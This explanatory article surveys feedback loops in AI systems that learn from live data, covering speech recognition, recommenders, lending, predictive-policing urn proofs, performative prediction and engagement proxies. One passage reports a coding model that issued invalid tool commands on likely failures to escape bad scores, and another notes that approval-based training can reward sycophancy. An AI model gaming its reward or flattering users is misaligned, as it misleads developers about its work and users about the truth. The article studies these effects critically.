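# Feedback loops in AI systems that learn from live data: how they entrench bias, misinformation and proxy metrics

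## How a deployed AI system comes to learn from its own effects

A feedback loop occurs when an AI system's output changes the data that shape its later outputs. Many systems in daily use have such loops. A music service picks songs and then learns from what people did with them. A lender's model decides who gets a loan, and the lender later fits a new model to those borrowers' repayment records. Engineers often build the loop on purpose, since fresh data keep a model accurate as tastes and prices change. But the fresh data are partly a result of the system's own output, so an early mistake can reappear in the data as apparent evidence. The mistake may be a false claim or a bias, meaning a systematic error that often falls more heavily on one group of people or kind of item.

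### A speech recogniser that loses its users

Speech recognition is the standard everyday example. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a recogniser that does well on average but badly on minority accents. People with those accents get discouraged and use it less, so they supply fewer recordings. The company then trains the next version mostly on everyone else's speech, and that version may serve people with minority accents even worse.

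Each link in this chain has some evidence behind it, but the quality varies. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on recordings from Washington State. On average, the systems got 15% of words wrong for Caucasian American speakers and between 20% and 23% for African American, ChicanX and Yakama speakers. The test used only 16 speakers reading from a word list, and it dates from 2022, so today's gap could be quite different.

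*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects, and 49.8% said that they stop using voice technology when it fails to recognise them. This is only limited evidence that such speakers leave, because the question was about ways of coping, the respondents all described themselves as regular users, and they were recruited through community centres, flyers and word of mouth rather than at random. Others keep using the technology but change how they talk. In Atlanta, 58.1% reported modifying their speech, and a participant on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." A company that trains on such recordings has data from these speakers but not in their usual accent.

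Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied the last link, from a group's share of the data to how accurately the system recognizes its speech, at Amazon's Alexa. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, they report that oversampling under-represented groups of speakers in training narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups with no loss of overall accuracy. So a group's share of the data does matter, and a company that looks for the problem can reduce it.

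Nobody in these works watched the whole circle turn in a live product. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled it instead, with a simple rule for the size of each group:

users next round = users this round × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. Suppose that share equals one minus the error rate, and 1,000 newcomers join each group every round. Even without retraining, a group with a steady 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 20% error rate at 5,000. Retraining makes matters worse because ordinary training minimises the average error, and the larger group has increasing weight in that average. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and nearly equal accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one slightly smaller, the model began to favour the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost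 vanished from the data.

The same researchers also had 1,000 online workers copy out tweets in African-American or Standard-American English using an autocomplete tool, then asked whether they would keep using the tool. This gave the researchers realistic retention rates, but they again simulated the later rounds because a full online experiment would have cost too much.

### Three ways the circle closes

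Retraining means fitting a model again on data that include records made since its deployment. How often this happens varies greatly, and some feedback loops need no retraining. A real-time system's behaviour changes in response to new data, through continuous updating, frequent retraining or live inputs to an unchanged model.

A continuously updated model learns almost without pause. The streaming service Yandex Music uses a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. The system learns from plays, skips and likes as they come in. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), new model weights reach the service every ten minutes, and the median delay from a listener's action to an updated model is 45 minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for live-stream advertising on the video platform Kuaishou, where the advertising system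 serves more than 400 million people a day.

Coding assistants now learn this way too, in quick batches. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, a programming software company, turns users' reactions to its coding model into a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours.

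Other operators retrain on a schedule. The recommender in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) is fully retrained once a day, with smaller updates in between. *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) outlines a shop whose main model trains at the end of each week on that week's data, while a small component for each customer adapts after every five interactions. A weekly schedule gives staff more time to notice something odd, but the feedback loop remains because the week's clicks still came from the week's recommendations.

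Switching off retraining does not necessarily stop a feedback loop, because a model's outputs can also affect its later inputs. Yandex's model takes each listener's history as an input, so even if the company stopped updating the weights, the songs the model played today would be part of the history it used to choose songs tomorrow. Ranking by click counts creates a similar loop, because items at the top get more clicks, which help keep them there. The same happens with a chatbot that looks up web pages if some of those pages repeat what chatbots said earlier.

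Some feedback channels are slower and less obvious to outsiders. Yandex's developers taught its model which songs are similar using 220 to 240 million pairs of songs that the service's existing recommender had served together, and 20 million pairs from listening records. More than nine in ten of these examples therefore came from a recommender's choices.

### Five places where the output gets back in

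Feedback loops differ in what they change as well as in how quickly the data return. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 papers and sorted the loops in them by which of five parts of the decision process the output alters. Lending is a convenient example because a lender can have all five loops at once.

| What the output changes | Name of the loop | What happens at a lender | Bias it can affect |
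|---|---|---|---|
| Who is sampled | Sampling | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | Representation bias |
| The person's real characteristics | Individual | A refusal starves a small firm of cash, and the firm becomes a worse risk | Historical bias |
| The measured features | Feature | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement bias |
| The outcome | Outcome | A high predicted risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default likelier | Measurement bias |
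| The training data | ML model | The lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to | Representation bias |

Representation bias occurs when the data include too few examples from part of the population. Measurement bias occurs when the recorded quantity tracks the real one less closely for some people than for others. Historical bias can exist even when the records are perfectly accurate, because earlier unfair decisions helped shape the world they describe.

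A change in a person's real characteristics is easy to confuse with a change in the measured features, because viewing time can look the same in both cases. A news recommender that shifts a reader's political opinions creates a feedback loop through the person. If it only fills the page with football, the reader's recorded time on football goes up even though their tastes haven't changed, and the loop runs through the measurement.

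The interest-rate example is a self-fulfilling prediction, which means that it helps to cause the outcome it predicts. Strictly, it becomes a loop only when somebody feeds the resulting default back into the training or test data. The last row of the table shows selective observation, which means seeing outcomes only where the system chose to act. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refused leaves no repayment record, so the error never appears in the data. Predictive policing has the same problem because police record crime mainly in the places they patrol. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review that adopts the five types, adds that such records can end up in the test set as well as the training set. The evaluation then lacks the same kinds of outcomes that were missing from the model's training data.

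People also change their behavior deliberately to get a better result from the system. A loan applicant may open several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming any more able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call this kind of feedback loop adversarial, meaning strategic but not necessarily malicious.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop enlarges a deviation, and a balancing loop shrinks it. Engineers also call these loops "positive" and "negative", which can be confusing because some writers on AI use "negative feedback loop" for any loop with bad results. Either kind of loop can have good or bad results. A translation tool that attracts speakers of a small language, and then improves on their corrections, is in a reinforcing loop that most people would welcome. A balancing loop can hold a system at a bad level as well as at a good one. A reinforcing loop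 may also hit a ceiling and come to rest, and a balancing loop may overshoot and swing back and forth, so the type of loop doesn't determine whether a system is stable. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask where the system ends up.

Their simulations show why, using an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and one video to recommend. Each user has a true interest in the video, between 0 and 1, and a simple statistical model recommends it to those whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5.

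In the sampling version, average interest in the only video on offer is 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Users who get no recommendation leave, and each is replaced by a newcomer whose chance of belonging to a given group equals that group's current share of the platform. The second group falls from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stays there. Pagan and colleagues find it hard to classify this as a reinforcing loop, because the groups began almost equal in size and there was no initial shortage for the loop to enlarge. The result also depends a good deal on there being only one video, since a real platform would have others that might interest the second group more.

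The outcome is different in the feature version, where both groups have the same average interest but the platform's records understate the second group's interest by 0.2. Each round adds new information from users' behaviour, creating a balancing loop that removes the built-in error after about 50,000 steps. This works because the simulated behaviour accurately reflects users' interest, which real clicks may not do.

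In the outcome version, by contrast, a recommendation itself raises the chance of a click by 20%, and the lack of one lowers it by 20%. The model starts out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions for the two groups are roughly 0.2 above and 0.2 below their true interest. An operator who checked predictions against clicks would not notice the error, because the clicks have shifted too.

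In the training-data version, the model begins with no useful knowledge and learns only from users who received the recommendation. Its error soon disappears for the keener group but lasts far longer for the other group. The second error eventually fades only because noise in the records occasionally causes a member of that group to receive the recommendation, which gives the model the data it needs to correct the error.

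These calculations use invented users. They show that each kind of loop can behave in these ways under the stated rules, but not how often loops do so in practice.

### Proxy metrics and entrenchment

The imaginary platform learned from clicks because it could count them. A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. Engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, is the usual proxy for satisfaction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a medical algorithm, affecting millions of patients, that used the cost of patients' health care as a proxy for how ill they were. It selected far fewer Black patients for extra help than a measure of actual need would have. Baumann connects such cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value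 once it becomes a target.

A feedback loop makes a poor proxy worse, because continued training reinforces behavior that improves the measure without serving the goal. Cursor's developers at first discarded any example in which their coding model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a bad score. Jackson and colleagues report that the company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Training chatbots on users' approval can similarly reward sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

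Some effects outlast their cause. Entrenchment is the persistence of a loop's effects after somebody has removed what set it going, and *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* warns of self-reinforcing loops that end in harmful states of this hard-to-reverse kind. Suppose the speech company fixes its accent problem tomorrow. The people who gave up on the product have no reason to know. Liang and Wassink cite a finding that about 76% of those who find the effort and worry of voice assistants excessive will never return to them. On the other hand, 75.5% of their own respondents would give voice samples to help improve recognition, so a company willing to ask could probably recover the missing data sooner than the missing customers. (The 89 users in the simulation are not a case of entrenchment in this sense, because the rule that drove the others out was still in force.)

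### Three things that look like loops

A system can go wrong, and even get worse over time, without a feedback loop. A loop exists when the data would have been different had the system acted differently. Operators can check for this by keeping some users or cases away from the system, as a holdout group, and comparing them with the rest to measure the system's effect.

The most common problem that resembles a feedback loop is bias copied from old data. If past spending on Black patients was too low for their needs, a model that predicts spending will repeat the error every year at about the same size. Regular retraining does not by itself turn this into a loop. Pagan and colleagues point out that if every case enters the training data regardless of the system's decision, the data grow but the decisions do not influence them. A single audit cannot distinguish copied bias from a feedback loop,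 because a gap between groups looks the same whether it is stable or widening. Baumann criticizes many fairness audits for examining a system at only one point in time.

Distribution shift is any change over time in the data a model receives. A feedback loop can cause it, but so can a pandemic or a financial crisis. When defaults rise across a whole country, a lender's model will start making errors because of a change it did not cause. A rise only among borrowers whom the lender charged more because of the model is reason to suspect that the higher charges contributed, though those borrowers may already have been the most likely to default.

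Deliberate poisoning, where someone plants misleading records in the training data, is harder to separate from feedback. If an outsider would have planted the records regardless of the system's output, there is no feedback loop. The distinction is less clear when music fans try to get more plays for a little-known artist. Baumann describes experiments on a recommendation model from the streaming service Deezer, in which groups of users placed a song strategically in their playlists. By controlling less than 0.01% of the training data, they could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as the average song that appeared equally often. The technique is much like poisoning, but Pagan and colleagues count such collective action as a feedback loop because the fans are responding to what the recommender does. Whether the system's earlier output provoked the act depends on people's motives,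 which can seldom be determined from the training records alone.

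## Proofs that a learning loop can drift away from the truth

A proof about a learning loop covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a simulation shows only what happens under one set of numbers. But a proof does not apply to a system that breaks its assumptions, so its usefulness depends on how realistic they are. The best-known proofs concern police patrols and predictions that affect their own outcomes.

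### Police patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. Software counts the recorded crimes in each area and every day sends the officer to one of them at random, with probability proportional to its count. If the officer comes across a crime, the software adds one to that area's count. The other area's count stays the same that day, even if crimes happen there. The goal is for an area with 30% of the crime to get 30% of the patrols.

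Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Red balls stand for records from A and black balls for records from B. Each day somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back, adding another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, and that the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black. The chance that the next three records come out red, red, black is 6/10 × 7/11 × 4/12. The chance of red, black, red is 6/10 × 4/11 × 7/12, the same product in another order. The probability of any sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it adds. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias have the same property. The urn therefore behaves as if someone had picked a coin's bias at random at the start and then tossed that coin for every record. That bias is the long-run share of patrols in area A, and it is drawn from the beta distribution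 Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

With 6 and 4, that draw has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15, while the correct share is 0.5. In about a quarter of possible histories, the area that started behind finishes ahead. A bigger archive doesn't help if its records are split in the same proportion. With 600 and 400, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015, so the final share will almost certainly be close to 0.6, which is wrong. An operator would see a steady figure based on a growing number of records and could easily mistake it for the true share.

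Now let the crime rates differ. Write x for A's share of the balls, N for the total, and λ_A and λ_B for the chance that a visit to each area turns up a crime. A visit adds a red ball with probability xλ_A and a black one with probability (1 − x)λ_B. The average change in x from one visit is then

(λ_A − λ_B) × x(1 − x) / (N + 1)

With equal rates this is zero, so nothing pulls the share back to one half. With unequal rates it always favours the area with more crime, and it vanishes only when x reaches 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to show that the share does converge to one of these extremes. If visits find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, all patrols end up in B with probability 1, although the correct split would be about 48 to 52.

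### How long the drift takes

"With probability 1" describes the limit after endlessly many visits, which no police force would reach. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows roughly how slow the drift is. If we ignore chance and follow the average path, each count grows, in percentage terms, at a pace proportional to its area's crime rate, so while A's count grows by a factor g, B's grows by g to the power 1.1. If the two counts start equal, the ratio of B's count to A's is therefore g to the power 0.1. For B to have ten times as many records as A, A's count must grow ten-billion-fold. Even a two-to-one lead requires A's count to grow about a thousandfold. A general theorem in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) gives the same rate, with the smaller count growing like the number of visits to the power 10/11.

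The drift is much faster when the software trains only on recent records. The formula for the average change divides by the number of records, so the drift slows as records accumulate. If the software discards old records as new ones arrive, the total stops growing and so does this slowing effect. Suppose the software starts with 500 records from each area, with the same rates of 10% and 11%. By the same average-path reasoning, a tenfold lead takes about 230,000 visits if the software always keeps only the latest 1,000 records, and about 500 trillion if it keeps everything.

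Forgetting also creates a danger that the theorem does not cover, because all of one area's records may expire by chance. If the officer's own discoveries are the only source of data, the officer then never returns to that area, even if it has more crime. Ensign and colleagues knew of no exact theory for an urn with forgetting, so they studied it by simulation.

### Residents' reports and a correction

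Police also hear about crime from residents, who can call from an area where no officer is on patrol. Let w_d be the weight the software gives to crimes that officers discover and w_r the weight it gives to reports, with the two adding up to 1. Write d_A and d_B for the discovery rates and r_A and r_B for the reporting rates, and let A be the area with less crime. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share of the patrols now settles at

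x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ ), where κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

Here λ* is the correct share, r_A/(r_A + r_B). According to the paper, reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. Putting numbers into the formula suggests that they can weaken it a great deal. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and equal weights, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols. Its correct share is 52.4%, and without reports it would get 100%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, B gets 62.4%.

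That mild outcome depends on residents of both areas reporting crime at its true rate, whether or not police are present. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions, but they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If residents of one area rarely call the police, the reports will undercount crime there, which introduces another error.

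Their correction filters the records that officers generate. After an officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and keeps the new record only if that ball has the other colour. A record from A then enters with probability xλ_A(1 − x) and a record from B with probability (1 − x)λ_B x. Both probabilities contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B and the urn settles at the correct shares. If police spend 90% of their days in A, for example, the software drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

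When patrols are split 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates, this correction discards 82% of what the officer finds. Weighting the records instead of dropping them would avoid this loss. Both methods require the operator to know how likely each visit was, and no adjustment can recover crimes in an area that police never visit. The software need not discard any residents' reports, because patrols did not produce them, but it must count them at full weight for the area that the officer did not visit.

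### The Oakland runs

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. The starting counts were 609 and 379, the numbers of recorded incidents in the two areas that had the most. They took the true rates, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, from estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had prepared for an earlier simulation, so the correct share for the first area is 56.7%. Every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round.

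Across 1,000 runs using only crimes that officers discovered, the uncorrected loop's share for the first area went to 100%, while the corrected loop's settled near the right value. Adding residents' reports at equal weight brought the uncorrected loop closer to the right share, but it was still off. By the formula above, it settles at about 60%.

The researchers mention that they found "similar results" without forgetting. They presumably mean that the path moves in the same direction, since a similar distance over the 1,000 days of their charts would be hard to reconcile with the speed calculation. With one visit a day, the average path goes from 62% to only about 70% in that time without forgetting, but passes 90% with 1% forgetting.

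The 100% result also comes from the urn model, not from any commercial product. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a widely used system that models crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, its predictions did not settle on one area. Over 300 simulated years, each with training on the previous 180 days, they fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not converge to the correct share. After the researchers filtered the records in the same way, the predictions fluctuated around the correct share. The simulation chose areas at random in proportion to predicted crime, which is less extreme than the usual practice. According to the paper, real users send officers to the areas with the highest predictions. In an urn model that used that rule and kept all its past data, the area that started behind would never get a visit.

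Other assumptions could push the result either way. The model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime, they would reduce the number of new records, which would create a balancing loop. The model also keeps the rates fixed, but *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used fuller crime data from Baltimore and found that bias depended on shifts in that data rather than growing steadily.

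### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, the software affects which crimes the police see, but not how much crime there is. But if a lender charges a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, that rate can cause the default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted.

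Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that appear once that model is in use. Each retraining picks the model with the lowest average error on the latest D(θ). A model is stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is judged on the data it would produce.

Imagine a platform that predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video. Left to themselves, they would watch for 10 minutes. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the viewing time that the platform has just measured:

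θ(next) = 10 + 0.5 × θ

The table shows the predictions this rule produces, starting from 10, with feedback of 0.5 and then with stronger feedback of 1.1.

| Round | Prediction (0.5) | Viewing time | Error | Prediction (1.1) | Viewing time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 21 | 33.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
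| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 46.4 | 61.1 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 0.01 | 159.4 | 185.3 | 25.9 |

With a feedback of 0.5, the prediction settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. At that point it fits the data exactly, even though it is twice the uninfluenced value of 10. The first prediction was right about what people would have watched unprompted, but it had the largest measured error. Someone checking predictions against outcomes would conclude that retraining had fixed a poor first model.

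The figure of 20 is a correct forecast of viewing on this platform, but it is twice too high as a measure of how much people want to watch the video. The error matters if the platform pays creators or picks new videos based on that measure. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) addresses the general problem. It presents methods for finding predictors that shape the data yet make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes, and then examines whether such predictors are useful.

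With a feedback of 1.1, each round adds more than the one before, so the total keeps growing until something outside the equation, such as the length of the day, stops it.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining must settle, using three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure of difference between data sets is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
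- β is the smoothness of the loss, the function that scores errors. The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction. A high γ pins down the best model firmly, so that a small change in the data cannot move it far.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, and repeated retraining leads from any starting model to the same stable one. For squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the threshold is 1, which is why retraining settles when the feedback is 0.5 but not when it is 1.1.

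Retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails. If the loss is a straight line, retraining can flip between 1 and −1 for ever, however weak the feedback. Retraining can also cycle when outcomes respond abruptly to predictions. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable prediction exists.

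In the video example, the stable and optimal predictions are both 20. They differ when a prediction also changes how uncertain the outcome is, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin. With suitable numbers, an event has a 70% chance of happening without the model's influence. The stable model predicts 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model overstates the chance, but its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its influence makes the event more certain and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only the lowest prediction error, so a system that pursued it would gain by steering people.

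### Errors that disappear as the loop runs

In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) study how the distribution of the errors an operator would measure, the gaps between outcome and prediction, changes from one step to the next. Their main theorem assumes that this distribution always lies below a curve of fixed shape, which is rescaled at each step by a number ψ. If ψ grows without limit, the curve gets narrower and taller, and the errors all shrink to zero. If ψ instead goes to zero, the curve flattens and the errors spread out without limit.

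Shrinking errors are hard for anyone monitoring a system to interpret, because a reinforcing loop can be at work while every accuracy measure improves. In their experiments, a model predicted outcomes for 2,000 artificial items, and each time an item came up, a new value could replace its recorded outcome. The experiments varied the chance that the new value was based on the prediction and the amount of noise separating the two. When every new value was an exact copy of the prediction, the errors fell to zero because the model was training on its own output. When every new value was based on a prediction but with a lot of noise, the errors grew. When predictions were used only a tenth of the time, the errors hardly changed.

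Veprikov and colleagues assume the squeezing curve and leave its derivation to later research, so their theorem does not show which real systems will have one. They tested it only on synthetic data and linear models. The vanishing errors are also unsurprising once a distribution must fit under a curve that narrows to a point. The video example is more convincing on this point, because readers can easily see how its error falls from 5 to almost nothing while the prediction doubles.

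### Dropping the assumption of weak influence

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees nothing once feedback is strong or abrupt, and much of the recent theory tries to get past this limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that just above the threshold, finding a stable model becomes PPAD-hard. That makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody expects a fast method. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. However, the result concerns the worst cases, with many parameters confined to fixed ranges. For the single video with a feedback of 1.1, the stable point is easy to find by algebra, but it is minus 100 minutes, which is not a usable answer.

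Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a patient gets treatment, which sharply changes the likely outcome.

Their remedy is to choose at random among several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower error on the pooled data that the mixture produced. A stable mixture always exists, and they give an efficient way to find one without assuming anything about how predictions shape the data. In the case that flipped between 0 and 1, the system can choose at random between predicting exactly one half, which leads to an outcome of 0, and predicting slightly less, which leads to 1. No single prediction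 would have had a lower error on the pooled outcomes, so the mixture is stable. Every individual prediction is still wrong by about a half, so a stable mixture isn't necessarily accurate.

The method also requires a convex loss, and the number of models the operator must try out grows with the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might be able to try a few dozen new models a year. That could be enough for a small scoring formula but is far too few for a neural network with millions of parameters.

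### What survives strong feedback

A more hopeful result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that part of each outcome does not depend on the model, like the 10 minutes that people would watch anyway, and calls this part the stable signal. He then adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which turns the runaway example into

θ(next) = (10 + 1.1 × θ) / (1 + δ)

Any penalty above 0.1 now makes retraining settle, but the prediction it settles on ranges from 100 minutes with a penalty of 0.2 to under 5 minutes with a penalty of 2.2. A penalty of exactly 1.1 gives the true value of 10 minutes, but to choose it the operator must know the strength of the feedback, which two successive retrainings reveal under Hardt's assumptions. Hardt's summary is that rankings survive but absolute numbers do not. With any penalty above 0.1, a video that people would watch for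 20 minutes unprompted ends up with twice the prediction of a 10-minute one.

Even the ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose one video would get 10 minutes unprompted and has a feedback of 0.5, while another would get 12 minutes and has a feedback of 0.2. Without a penalty, the first settles at 20 minutes and the second at 15, so the less attractive video ranks higher. Hardt shows that retraining can still converge despite such differences, but the result may no longer follow the stable signal. This seems a serious limitation for recommender systems, where front-page placement probably helps some kinds of item much more than others.

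His result also requires at least a little data on every kind of item in every round. The urn model stops meeting this requirement as one area's share of patrols falls towards zero. Residents' reports still provide data on that area because they don't depend on patrols, which is why even a small weight on them makes such a difference.

The same algebra applies to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. If a tenth of each round's data is genuine, the gap between the model and genuine text shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to a tenth of its size after 22 rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data and adds the same mixture each round, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, and the same improvement takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Keeping old data, which slowed the urn's drift away from the truth,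 here slows the model's return to it. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data in each round, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can make rare expressions disappear from a model's output.

### Several learners, and people outside the data

Most of these results concern a single model acting alone. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) examines when retraining converges if several agents retrain at the same time on data that all their models have shaped. Sharing an audience can destabilize models that would each be stable alone. If people would watch for 10 minutes anyway and each minute a platform predicts adds 0.6 minutes of viewing, its prediction settles at 25 minutes. If two platforms have that effect on the same audience and make the same prediction, the combined feedback is 1.2 and both predictions grow without limit. Each company could test its own model, find the feedback safely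 below 1, and miss the problem.

The proofs also tend to assume that the people in the data react like everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) treat the two groups separately, such as an app's existing users and all its potential users. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data but fails for everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large this discrepancy can be and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They were surprised to find that retraining on the distorted sample can improve the guarantee for the wider population.

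## Models and simulations of recommender systems rewarded for engagement

The theorems about retraining concern prediction error, which can fall almost to zero while a platform serves its users badly. Models of recommender systems also describe the users, who may watch more than they meant to, change their tastes or leave.

### One turn of the cycle

When someone opens a video app, its recommender predicts how they would respond to each of many candidate videos, for example how likely they are to click or how many minutes they would watch. It ranks the videos by that prediction and shows the top few. The app then records what the person did, but only for the videos they saw, and the company uses this record to update the recommender.

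Ranking by a proxy metric tends to select the items whose value the metric most overestimates. Suppose an app has nine videos, each with a value of 4, 5 or 6, which is the rating viewers would give it on reflection. Each video's score, which predicts clicks, is its value plus or minus one point for its title.

| Value | Score with a dull title (−1) | Score with a plain title (0) | Score with an enticing title (+1) |
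|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Across all nine videos, the average score equals the average value, so the proxy is unbiased overall, but the app shows only the three videos with the highest scores. Those three have an average score of 6.33 and an average value of 5.67, so the score overstates what viewers get by two thirds of a point. If titles matter more, adding or subtracting three points, the top three are the three videos with enticing titles. Their average value is 5, which is no better than choosing at random.

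Retraining lowers a video's score when the model has predicted too many clicks, because the app shows the video and records fewer clicks than predicted. It does not lower the scores of videos with enticing titles, because those videos get the predicted clicks.

### Watching more than one wants to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that clicks can fail to show what people like, even if a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

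Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and counts only the reflective side's benefit. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next item without deciding to.

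The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

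| q | p | Session length (items) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A ten-item session can thus come from a very satisfied user or from one who gets nothing from the visit, and the platform cannot tell which from session length alone. If p rises above 5/6 while q stays at 0.8, the net benefit is negative, so a user who foresees this stops visiting. As p rises, engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

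Engagement can also be a good guide to the user's benefit, up to a point. Suppose that more gripping items are also more valuable, so that v equals 2 + p. With q at 0.8, the user's benefit peaks when p is about 0.55 and sessions last 6.2 items. Engagement continues to rise until p is about 0.90 and sessions last 14.5 items, but by then the user no longer benefits.

The argument holds only if some content appeals to impulse and the platform judges its changes by behaviour during the session. If no content appeals to impulse and the company simply makes its videos better, longer sessions do mean happier users. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how a visit will turn out. Those who underestimate how long they will stay could keep visiting even though it leaves them worse off. But real users differ in how easily they get hooked, so some would presumably quit before others, giving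 the company a warning that the model omits.

### Scoring better by changing the users

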